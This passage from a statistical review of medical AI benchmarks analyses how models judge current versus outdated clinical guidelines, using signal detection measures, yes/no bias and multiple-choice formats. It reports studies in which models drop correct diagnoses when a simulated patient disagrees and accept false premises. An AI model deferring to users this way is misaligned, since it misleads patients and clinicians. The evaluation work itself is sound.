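| Yes nine times in ten, at random | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Yes twice in ten, at random | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Always no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |

The balanced score passes this check, since a model that answers blindly scores 0.5 however often it says yes. The conflict ratio fails it. Answering by coin flip gives a ratio of 0.33, slightly better than the best of the seven models, and answering at random but rarely saying yes gives a ratio close to zero. A low conflict ratio is therefore evidence of consistent medical beliefs only if the model also endorses a good share of the current recommendations.

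Ministral-8B's ratio looks quite different in this light. With an adherence rate of 0.40 and 20% of altered versions endorsed, independent answers would produce a ratio of about 0.15, and a lower adherence rate would make it lower still. The actual figure of 0.34 is more than twice that. When Ministral-8B endorsed one version of a recommendation, it was considerably more likely than usual to endorse the other. It had the lowest ratio of the seven because it endorsed so little. The same figures imply that it rejected both versions in at least 55% of pairs, all of which the ratio ignores. (These estimates are approximate because the published 0.34 is an average over the five kinds of edit.)

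Agreeing often raises the lowest conflict ratio a model can get. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% of current recommendations and 72.2% of altered ones. Those shares add up to 164.2%, so it must have endorsed both versions in at least 64.2% of pairs, and its conflict ratio cannot be lower than 0.64 regardless of which recommendations it endorsed. For GPT-4o the minimum is 0.505. Wu and colleagues note that larger models did not contradict themselves less than smaller ones, and that Qwen2.5-72B mostly contradicted itself more than Qwen2.5-7B. A stronger tendency to agree could produce that result by itself.

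### Separating knowledge from readiness to agree

Psychologists have long had the same problem with memory tests. Someone who says yes to every word on a recognition test will correctly identify all the words they saw earlier, but will also wrongly claim to have seen the rest. Signal detection theory describes such answers with two numbers. *Sensitivity* (*d*′) is how well the person distinguishes words they saw from words they did not, and the *criterion* (*c*) is how much evidence they require before saying yes.

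*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard version for recognition memory. Familiarity varies from item to item along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on *d*′/2 for old items and −*d*′/2 for new ones. The person says yes whenever an item's familiarity exceeds a criterion, *c*. A criterion below zero produces more yes answers to both kinds of item, and one above zero produces fewer.

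For a test like DriftMedQA, current recommendations take the place of old items, altered ones take the place of new items, and the signal is how acceptable the advice seems. The probabilities of a yes are then:

- for current advice, Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)
- for altered advice, Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Calculating *d*′ and *c* from the observed rates requires the inverse of Φ, usually written *z*. If *H* is the share of current recommendations the model endorses (the adherence rate) and *F* is the share of altered ones it endorses (one minus the rejection rate), then *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

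For GPT-4o, *H* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.605. Their *z* values are 1.28 and 0.27, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.0 and a *c* of about −0.77. For Qwen2.5-72B, *H* is 0.92 and *F* is 0.722, with *z* values of 1.41 and 0.59, so *d*′ is about 0.8 and *c* about −1.0. Qwen2.5-72B had the higher adherence rate because it was more inclined to agree with any recommendation, current or altered, but it was slightly worse at telling the two apart.

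Sensitivity can be converted to accuracy at picking the better advice from one current and one altered scenario, drawn at random. Under the same assumptions, a *d*′ of 1.0 corresponds to choosing correctly about 76% of the time, and 0.8 to about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ceiling on the balanced score also puts limits on the three models with the highest rejection rates.

| Model | Adherence | Rejection | Sensitivity *d*′ | Criterion *c* |
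|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.395 | 1.0 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 0.278 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Ministral-8B | at most 0.40 | 0.80 | at most 0.59 | at least 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-27B | at most 0.52 | 0.68 | at most 0.52 | at least 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | at most 0.57 | 0.63 | at most 0.51 | at least 0.08 |

The three models that rejected the most altered advice were all worse than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B at telling it from current advice, though those two rejected far less of it. The theory predicts that if GPT-4o had been strict enough to reject 80% of the altered versions, as Ministral-8B did, it would still have endorsed about 57% of the current ones, compared with at most 40% for Ministral-8B.

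The balanced score gives no credit for blind agreement, but it has a weakness in that a criterion far from zero lowers it even when sensitivity is unchanged. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, GPT-4o would have scored 0.69 instead of 0.65, and Qwen2.5-72B 0.66 instead of 0.60. Two models with similar balanced scores can also have opposite faults. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when a model should call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

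In the same study, Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it answered. They then trained four models to imitate the behaviour that this produced in them, which moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. A developer could presumably raise a medical model's rejection rate in the same way without improving its medical knowledge, and this would be detectable only from the adherence rate.

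### What the criterion can and cannot reveal

GPT-4o's criterion of −0.77 depends partly on the test, because zero on this scale is the midpoint between the two groups of items. Dong and colleagues warn that when test writers supply yes-or-no labels, the criterion depends on the mix of examples, so comparisons between tests are not valid. DriftMedQA's altered recommendations are close copies of good ones, and some may be acceptable for the patient described, so a careful reader with no tendency to agree might still accept many of them. Adding some plainly absurd recommendations would help to distinguish this from a habit of agreeing, since a model with that habit should accept those too.

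The wording of the question also affects a model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open-weight models whether people or AI had written various German texts, and sometimes told them how common each kind was. The models changed their answers accordingly, but base models, which have had no training as assistants, shifted less than the stated odds warranted, and most of the assistant versions shifted more. Half of DriftMedQA's scenarios are wrong, whereas most advice a doctor checks is probably sound. A model that treats advice as usually sound will answer yes more often, which would be reasonable in a clinic but lowers its score on the test.

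Laubrock points out, however, that a tendency to agree moves the answers to both kinds of item in the same direction, so it cannot make sensitivity (*d*′) negative. A negative *d*′ would mean that the model agreed with the altered advice more often than with the current advice. This could happen on some of DriftMedQA's drug pairs if the altered version names a newer drug than the guideline does. Calculating *d*′ separately for each kind of edit would show whether it does.

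The two-curve model fits any single pair of rates exactly, so the rates can't show whether the curves have equal spread. Checking that requires more information, such as a confidence rating with each answer. The formulas also fail for a language model that always says yes, because *z*(1) is infinite. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) mentions a standard correction for such extreme proportions. The correction adds half an item to each count of yes answers and one to each total. With 2,145 scenarios of each kind, a language model that always says yes then gets a *d*′ of zero and a *c* of about −3.5, which correctly indicate no ability to tell the two kinds apart and a strong tendency to say yes.

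### Giving credit only when both answers are right

*Joint pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model endorses the current version of a recommendation and rejects the outdated one. A model that always says yes, or always says no, scores zero. A model that says yes at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is never more than 0.25. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent in medical testing. It credits a model with a multiple-choice question only if the model answers every variation correctly.

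Wu and colleagues do not report joint pair accuracy, but its range can be calculated from the rates they do report. In 100 pairs, GPT-4o would endorse 90 current recommendations and reject 39.5 altered ones. It would get both versions right in at most 39.5 pairs and at least 29.5, because at most 10 of the rejections can fall in pairs where it got the current version wrong. Its joint pair accuracy is therefore between 0.295 and 0.395. In general, the minimum is the adherence rate plus the rejection rate minus one (or zero, if that is negative), and the maximum is the smaller of the two rates.

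The range for Qwen2.5-72B is 0.198 to 0.278, so GPT-4o must have done better on this measure, even though the exact figures are unknown. For Ministral-8B, the conflict ratio allows a closer estimate because it shows roughly how often the model endorsed both versions in a pair. If its adherence rate was 0.40, the highest possible value, it endorsed both versions in about 15% of pairs and only the current version in about 25%. Its joint pair accuracy was therefore at most about 0.25, which is what random guessing would score, despite its good scores for rejection and consistency.

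Joint pair accuracy is not enough on its own. Qwen2.5-72B answers yes so often that it rarely gets the second half of a pair right, so it may well score below the 0.25 expected from coin flips, even though its sensitivity is clearly above zero. A model also fails the whole pair if it answers "yes" to an altered version that happens to suit the patient, although that answer is medically correct. And because each pair is scored all or nothing, a model that improves on only one kind of error may show little progress.

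A stricter variant would give credit for a recommendation only if the model answered all 22 questions about it correctly, across all eleven settings. This would test whether the model applies the recommendation regardless of the patient's background or opinions. Few of the 2024 models would have scored well on it. The score would be based on only 195 recommendations, and a single badly written scenario could cost the model credit for any of them.

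### Do language models lean towards yes or towards no?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, an effect that survey researchers call acquiescence and put at around 10%. Most recent studies of language models answering plain yes-or-no questions have instead found a lean towards "no" or a lean that differs between models.

*RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" in every model tested on yes-or-no datasets. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked about the same proposition with opposite wordings, so that a consistent model would have to switch between "yes" and "no". With plain questions, every combination of model and language showed a preference for "no". This preference averaged 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no preference, and it varied between combinations. The models also tended to favour whichever proposition contained the term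 named in the question. A question that names a treatment might therefore pull a model towards accepting that treatment, even if the model slightly prefers the word "no".

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) is especially relevant because three of its five models, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-27B, were also tested on DriftMedQA. Braun asked the models about legal texts, first with two named options ("valid" or "void") and then as a yes-or-no question. In English, GPT-4o chose the first option for 63% of the 3,394 items, but said yes to the equivalent question for only 37%. The other four models also said yes less often than they chose the first option, and Braun concluded that language models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

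Braun's counts make that conclusion doubtful. Braun also asked the models whether they agreed with a statement and, separately, whether they disagreed with it. A consistent model would answer yes to exactly one of these questions, giving 3,394 yes answers across the two wordings. GPT-4o came close, with 3,335. The other four answered yes too often, between 4,076 and 4,414 times, perhaps because they misinterpreted "Do you disagree?" The two-option question nearly always listed the same option first, so a tendency to choose the first option could also explain part of the drop when Braun removed it. The experiment does show that the form of the question greatly changes the answers.

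Larger comparisons suggest that models do not all lean toward the same answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short inferences, such as whether someone who is "probably" coming to a party "might" be there. Most models consistently favored one answer, some yes and others no. Because average accuracy can hide this preference, the paper scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on yes-items and no-items. Only nine of the 29 did better than chance. Under this rule, GPT-4o would score 0.395 on DriftMedQA and Qwen2.5-72B would score 0.278, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The rule is useful for flagging a bias toward one answer, but it would rank random guessing above a model with real but modest sensitivity.

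Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a household tool was wise in a given situation. Of the 21 models with a reliable estimate, 18 were too reluctant to say yes. Reversing the question showed that, for four of the 16 models they examined more closely, this reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "No". The other 12 were still reluctant after that preference was removed. One release of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned towards yes and another release of the same model leaned towards no, so a model's size or maker does not predict which way it leans.

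Newer models still have this problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, independently varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels. All 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a strong bias towards the word "no" and a weaker one towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, had almost no bias towards either word but was biased towards the affirmative verdict, even when the answers were neutral labels such as A and B. The strength of that bias was 0.42, where 1 is the maximum.

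These results suggest that asking each question in reverse ("Does this advice conflict with the current guideline?") is not enough to correct a medical test. Reversal would have detected Sonnet 4.5's bias toward a word, but not GPT-5.6-Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict. The same items should therefore also appear with neutral labels in varied positions.

GPT-4o endorsed 75% of DriftMedQA's scenarios and Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 82%, although only half should have been endorsed. GPT-4o had no comparable lean towards "yes" on legal texts, so the medical material is a more likely cause than a general tendency to agree. The altered recommendations are fluent and specific, and they appear in scenarios written as if the recommendations made sense.

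### Accepting false premises in medical questions

Other medical studies have found that models accept false statements when a question takes them for granted. In *Cancer-Myth* (2025), physicians graded answers to real questions from cancer patients. The three language models tested received higher average scores than social workers, with 4.13 for GPT-4-Turbo and 3.20 for the social workers. Yet the physicians noticed that the models often answered questions based on false beliefs without correcting those beliefs. Good answers to sound questions, which are the counterpart of a high adherence rate, did not guarantee that the models would reject false beliefs.

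*MedRedFlag* (2026) measures the two sides of this failure separately on real patients' questions. One score records whether the answer addresses the false assumption, and the other records whether it accommodates the assumption by supplying what the patient asked for. Clinicians wrote the criteria for accommodation for a test set of 100 questions containing 169 false assumptions. Unlike a yes-or-no test, the two scores can record when a written answer does both, for example by noting that a treatment is unsuitable and then giving the dose.

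False information can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* added misleading statements to medical questions and tested 11 model configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The most damaging statements were formal and rule-like. False statements attributed to an authority succeeded 69.5% of the time, and invented exceptions to a rule succeeded 64.1% of the time. An altered guideline recommendation is much like these, since it states a precise rule in the style of an official body. This supports the idea that DriftMedQA's altered versions are hard to reject because of their wording, although the two tests use different questions and models.

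Pressure from the patient is another cause. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model acting as the clinician gave a diagnosis and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and a simulated patient then responded. When the patient did not push back, the models abandoned only 1.9% of the diagnoses they had rated 5. When the patient simply disagreed, the share ranged from 26.7% for MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, to 93.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models rated nearly every diagnosis 4 or 5, so a high rating was weak evidence of certainty, but the researchers got similar results when they measured certainty from the internal probabilities of six models.

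Abandoning a correct answer under pressure differs from accepting a false recommendation at first sight. But several of DriftMedQA's settings, including self-diagnosis and false consensus, include someone's opinion, so a model that defers to patients may endorse altered advice for that reason. Models also differ in how readily they give way. In *SICD*, a small experiment with ten cases per model, GPT-4o-mini fluently adopted a false clinical framing as the interference increased, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often rejected the false premise and defended the right diagnosis.

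A model with a low rejection rate may therefore not have learned the rule, but it may also tend to accept rule-like statements or agree with the person in the scenario. Testing the same recommendation as a bare statement, in a neutral scenario, and in a scenario where the patient favours it would show at which step the model begins to accept it.

### Why the plain rates are still worth reporting

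Despite these problems, the adherence and rejection rates are easier to use than *d*′ and *c*. A hospital can act on the finding that a model endorsed six in ten of the wrong recommendations, but few clinicians could say what a *d*′ of 1.0 means for their patients. The rates also require no assumption about bell curves.

A combined score can also hide the more serious of the two errors. *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)* reports how well models escalate patients to more urgent care when they should. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first, with a safety pass rate of 97.6%. It missed only 3.2% of the 156 cases that needed escalation, but it also escalated 71.3% of the 94 cases that did not. A hospital with empty beds might accept that many unnecessary escalations, but one with a crowded emergency department would not. The later *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* compares models with a policy of escalating every patient,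 and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than that policy. Reports on medical yes-or-no tests could likewise list the scores for "always yes" and "always no" beside the models' scores.

With both rates, readers can decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Suppose Ministral-8B had the highest adherence rate its scores allow, 0.40. Compared with GPT-4o, it would reject 50 more current recommendations in every 100 and accept 40.5 fewer altered ones. If current and altered recommendations were equally common, as in the test, Ministral-8B would be the safer choice whenever accepting an altered recommendation was more than about 1.2 times as harmful as rejecting a current one. If only one recommendation in ten were altered, accepting it would have to be more than about 11 times as harmful. The balanced score doesn't reflect these differences because it always gives the two error rates equal weight.

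The rates also preserve information that the combined scores lose. Readers can calculate the balanced score, *d*′ and *c*, and the range for joint pair accuracy from an adherence rate and a rejection rate, but they cannot work out the two rates from a balanced score alone. Qwen2.5-72B, which endorsed most of the altered advice, has a balanced score of 0.60, and so would a model that rejected 80% of the altered advice and 60% of the current advice.

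## Multiple-choice questions and questions about a given year

When a model has to choose between a current recommendation and a superseded one, a tendency to say yes cannot help it. Guan and colleagues used this format for TempoMed-Bench, which has 721 multiple-choice questions drawn from real guideline revisions. But the format shows the model both versions at once, which a clinician's question rarely does, and a model can choose the current version without rejecting the old one as outdated.

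### How a TempoMed-Bench question works

Each question describes a clinical situation, names a guideline and its year, and asks which option that guideline supports. A language model wrote the questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. It gave each question four recommendations: the current one, the superseded one, and two distractors meant to sound plausible but match neither version. The fifth option is "I do not know".

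One question is about a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, a fatty liver, and blood results that indicate diabetes. She asks whether she is obese. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity she is not, because it requires a BMI of at least 25. The 2024 guideline also takes waist size and harm to health into account, so the correct option is to diagnose clinical obesity. One incorrect option is to rely on waist size alone, and the other is to order a body-fat scan but postpone diagnosis until her BMI reaches 25.

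A model that would accept any of the four recommendations still has to pick one, so its tendency to agree does not raise its score. A model that picks at random will be right 25% of the time.

However, test-takers can answer some questions without knowing the guideline. In one published example about radiotherapy safety checklists, the team in the scenario wants alerts for out-of-tolerance values, and only the option that reflects the current guideline mentions such alerts. That option is also the longest. Guan and colleagues had told the question-writing model to avoid both kinds of clue.

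### What the list of options gives away

Suppose a doctor who remembers the 2022 rule asks a model to confirm that a patient with a BMI of 24.2 is not obese. The doctor's question contains only the old rule, so the model has to recall the new one. TempoMed-Bench shows the model the new rule, so the model only has to recognise it.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with the answer options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model did significantly worse without the options, and the two models with specialist medical training lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from questions that are too vague without their options.

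*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, evolveQA, in which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence about what a model will write when a doctor asks an open question.

### The order of the options

The question-writing model always made the current recommendation option A and the outdated one option B, so a model that favoured A would look well informed. To reduce this problem, Guan and colleagues also asked each question with the options arranged in two other ways. They describe three ways to rearrange them: printing them in a different order with the same letters, moving their contents to different letters, and replacing the letters with others such as X and Y. Changing only the printed order leaves the current recommendation labelled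 A, so it does not reveal a preference for that letter.

Such preferences can be strong. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical model gave the same answer under all five orders of the options for only 23.4% of questions. When its prompt included worked examples, it chose A 76% of the time, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time. *Medmarks* (2026) found that shuffling the options still affects leading models on medical tests, but usually affects small models more.

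Option order can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't favor one position. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of a law-school admission test changed 25–30% of small models' answers and 0.5–6.2% of leading models' answers. The changes corrected answers about as often as they introduced errors, so average accuracy barely moved. Guan and colleagues publish only pooled results for their arrangements, which could hide the same instability.

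The position of the "I do not know" option also matters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that, on questions about social bias, moving the options changed whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8% of items, although the overall abstention rate changed little.

### What the models chose

The main results pool the three arrangements, for 2,163 answers per model. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the superseded option's share of the answers that chose either the current or the superseded option. The other figures are percentages of all answers.

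| Model | Current | Superseded | Distractors | "I do not know" | Invalid | Superseded share of the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11 | 16.85 | 3.06 | 0.00 | 8.98 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 70.69 | 15.05 | 2.87 | 2.50 | 8.89 | 18% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.10 | 24.97 | 14.75 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.64 | 23.81 | 16.09 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.16 | 22.65 | 18.82 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 28% |
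| OLMo-3-7B | 57.51 | 22.98 | 14.98 | 4.53 | 0.00 | 29% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.43 | 24.27 | 17.85 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92 | 25.29 | 14.01 | 5.59 | 0.18 | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.05 | 18.49 | 6.33 | 14.66 | 6.47 | 25% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.68 | 15.58 | 6.33 | 24.36 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.63 | 27.14 | 15.63 | 3.56 | 0.05 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.32 | 15.86 | 6.20 | 31.62 | 0.00 | 26% |
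| Qwen3-4B | 46.28 | 17.89 | 10.59 | 25.24 | 0.00 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95 | 7.59 | 1.67 | 36.67 | 9.12 | 14% |

Every model chose the superseded option more often than the two distractors combined. GPT-5 chose it about ten times as often as the average distractor (15.05% against 1.4%). Models would produce this result if they had retained old advice, but also if the distractors were weak. One distractor in the radiotherapy question, for example, is to remove human checks altogether.

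GPT-4o chose the superseded option half as often as GPT-5, mostly because it answered "I do not know" in 36.67% of cases, against 2.50% for GPT-5. When the models did choose either the current or the superseded option, GPT-4o chose the superseded one about 14% of the time and GPT-5 about 18%.

Even the 14% and 18% are not fully comparable, because GPT-4o presumably abstained on the questions it found hardest. If it had answered all of those questions correctly, it would have chosen the current option in 81.62% of cases. If it had chosen the old option on all of them, it would have done so in 44.26% of cases. These limits are too far apart to show which model knows the revisions better.

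Excluding abstentions can also reverse a ranking. MedGemma-27B had lower accuracy than the much smaller MedGemma-4B (53.68% against 60.10%), but it abstained on a quarter of the questions. When it did give a valid answer, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for MedGemma-4B.

A model may also abstain for reasons other than ignorance. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "Unknown" option to questions that three models had already answered without it. The models chose "Unknown" on only 0.6–2.5% of four-option medical questions, but on 34.5% of true-or-false logic problems. A meaningless extra option such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and when the researchers removed the option, the models solved about 66% of the problems on which they had abstained. Researchers should therefore be particularly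 careful about adding "I do not know" to yes-or-no tests, and should ideally report results with and without it.

### Two different accuracies for GPT-5

Guan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with search tools. In that experiment, they report higher figures for the models without tools than they do elsewhere in the paper: 79.7% instead of 70.69% for GPT-5, and 78.1% instead of 71.11% for GPT-4.1. They do not explain the difference.

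The most likely reason is that the higher figures leave out "I do not know" and invalid answers, which the main table counts as wrong. Without them, GPT-5's accuracy becomes 70.69 ÷ 88.61, or 79.8%, and GPT-4.1's becomes 71.11 ÷ 91.02, or 78.1%. Another possibility is that the search experiment used only the original arrangement of each question, and that most of the invalid answers came from the other arrangements. In either case, figures from the two tables are not comparable. GPT-5 scored 85.3% with one of the search tools, which is a gain of 5.6 points over the higher figure of 79.7% but would appear to be a gain of 14.6 points over the main table's 70.69%.

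### Avoiding the old option is not rejecting it

GPT-4o avoided the superseded option in 92.41% of its answers and GPT-5 in 84.95%. These are not rejection rates, because a model can also avoid the option by abstaining, choosing a distractor or giving an invalid answer. Even if a model chooses the current recommendation, this shows only that it prefers that recommendation to the old one. It might well endorse the old one if a doctor presented it alone.

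A better test would replace the current recommendation with "none of these", so that the model could answer correctly only by rejecting the superseded recommendation and all the distractors. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) made this substitution in medical exam questions, though not to test outdated advice.

Such a test also needs questions whose options include the correct answer, since a model could otherwise score perfectly by always choosing "none". *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) therefore reports both how often a model answers when the correct answer is missing and how often it declines when the correct answer is present. In a yes-or-no test, the corresponding errors are accepting outdated advice and rejecting current advice.

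### Asking for an older guideline

Guan and colleagues also replaced the year in each question with the year of the earlier guideline, which makes the superseded option correct. In the Korean example, changing 2024 to 2022 means that the woman no longer counts as obese. The models' accuracy on these questions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the original questions. GPT-5 fell from 79.7% to 37.73% and GPT-4.1 from 78.1% to 27.35%.

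The year in the question had some effect on the models' answers. Excluding abstentions and invalid answers, GPT-5 chose the old option about 17% of the time when the question named the newer guideline and 37.73% of the time when it named the older one. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from about 19% to 27.35%.

Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget older guidelines. The questions could also be part of the cause, because the scenario and options stay the same when the year changes. In the radiotherapy question, the clues that point to the current option would still point to it when the question gives a year for which that option is wrong.

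Models can use an earlier date when they know the facts well. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended in an earlier year. The models switched to the older answer on about 82.5% of direct factual questions, such as who was president, but on only 19.2% of questions where they had to work out the consequences of not knowing about a later event. The researchers had removed questions that none of their checking models could answer when asked normally. TempoMed-Bench has no such filter, so models may score low on its historical questions because they never learned about the revisions.

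### Testing every year from 2000 to 2026

Guan and colleagues also tested models on when recommendations changed, using only guideline histories with exactly two versions. They asked whether a model agreed with a statement "according to the most recent guideline on or before" a given year, and offered "yes", "no" and "I do not know" as answers. They asked this for each year from 2000 to 2026, once with the current recommendation and once with the superseded one, which gives 54 answers for each history.

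The published percentages are all multiples of 1/55, which implies 55 histories. Converted to counts, they are:

| Pattern | Answers across the years | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transition | Switches from the old statement to the new one in the right year | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong transition | Switches in the wrong year | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
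| Only latest | Always accepts the new and rejects the old | 7 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Only prior | Always accepts the old and rejects the new | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| All true | Accepts both in every year | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 29 |
| All false | Rejects both in every year | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Inconsistent | Anything else | 43 | 35 | 27 | 32 | 19 |

GPT-5 showed the correct pattern for two of the 55 histories (3.64%), and GPT-4.1 for one. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 0.4% to 12.5%. MedGemma-4B accepted both statements in every year for 29 of the histories, which suggests that the tendency to agree has returned with the yes-or-no format.

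The correct pattern is also hard to achieve. If one wrong answer breaks it, a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of the 54 answers right would produce it in only about 6% of histories (0.95^54).

Some of the expected answers are doubtful too. Guan and colleagues expect a "yes" to the old statement in every year before the update. But the oldest superseded guideline in TempoMed-Bench dates from 2001, so none of the histories has a guideline for 2000, and many have none for years after that. A model that correctly answers "no" or "I do not know" for those years departs from the expected pattern.

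The "only latest" pattern is harmless for a doctor treating a patient today. The answers for 2026 alone would be more useful, because they are in effect a yes-or-no test with real superseded recommendations. They would give an adherence rate, a rejection rate and a joint pair accuracy, but the paper does not report the 2026 answers separately.

### What the date in a question does

A tester could ask what the current hepatitis B treatment threshold is, what it is as of December 2026, or what threshold the World Health Organization recommended in its 2024 guideline. The same model may answer these questions differently.

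A question that asks for the "current" recommendation leaves the model to work out the date. Zeng and colleagues use this wording when they test models without supplying guideline text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated what year small open models take it to be, both by asking them and by checking at which year they switch from "was" to "will" after phrases such as "In 2024 there". After instruction training, both methods gave a year close to the end of the training data. Putting a different year in the prompt changed the year the models stated in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. Telling a model the date may therefore not change which events it treats as past.

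Models can know about a change and still give outdated answers to undated questions. Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 in July 2025, and Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. At least 20 models knew about the reform, in that they usually gave the new province when the question mentioned the reform. But when the question had no date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month raised that figure to as much as 100%. The old addresses may have prompted models to name the old provinces, and the result may not apply to medicine. Still, a model that gives outdated medical advice may know the current advice and fail to use it.

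The position of the date also mattered. When today's date was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) and reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. When the question itself included an "as of" date and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

Adding a date to the question also caused errors in two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, which began to place some communes in a neighbouring province although the communes' own province had kept its name. Tests on clinical recommendations should therefore include some that have not changed, to check whether a date leads the model to invent a revision.

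Stating a year in a question works only if every part of the question uses that year. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) prompts the model to read words such as "current", "now" and "latest" as referring to a named year. A medical version would also need an answer key that is correct for that year.

Naming the guideline and its year, as TempoMed-Bench does, leaves the least doubt about the right answer. But it also tells the model that a guideline came out that year, which a doctor relying on an old rule may not know. This format suits tests of whether a model knows a particular document. Undated questions are better for testing what answers an ordinary user would get.

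### Accuracy on newer guidelines

When Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the newest guideline, accuracy fell gradually for more recent years, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. Vladika and colleagues found a similar decline with Cochrane reviews, where the models' average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year.

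*LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on code libraries, in which some parts change between versions and others do not. Models did worse on newer versions of the parts that change, even if their training ended after all the versions had come out, while their scores on the stable parts stayed level. This supports the explanation that models do worse on newer material because less of their training text covers it. Guan and colleagues have no equivalent set of unchanged recommendations, so their newer questions could just be harder.

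A sharp drop does occur with other kinds of knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions and found that error jumped at each model's own cutoff, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally difficult. An event's outcome is unavailable before it happens, whereas a new recommendation often follows published trials and other societies' guidelines. A model can also sometimes infer from the list of options which answer is newer.

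The cutoff dates are uncertain, which would make any drop less sharp. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated that GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI had declared.

### Models with search tools

Search should help with revised guidelines, since the newest version may be online even if it is missing from the training data. Guan and colleagues tested two systems, ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools that includes literature search, and Biomni, an AI agent for biomedical research. Figures in brackets are percentage-point changes from the model without tools.

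| Model | Tools | Accuracy on the newer guideline | Accuracy on the older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1 | 27.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9 (−1.2) | 30.93 (+3.58) |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.20 (+1.10) | 29.56 (+2.21) |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7 | 37.73 |
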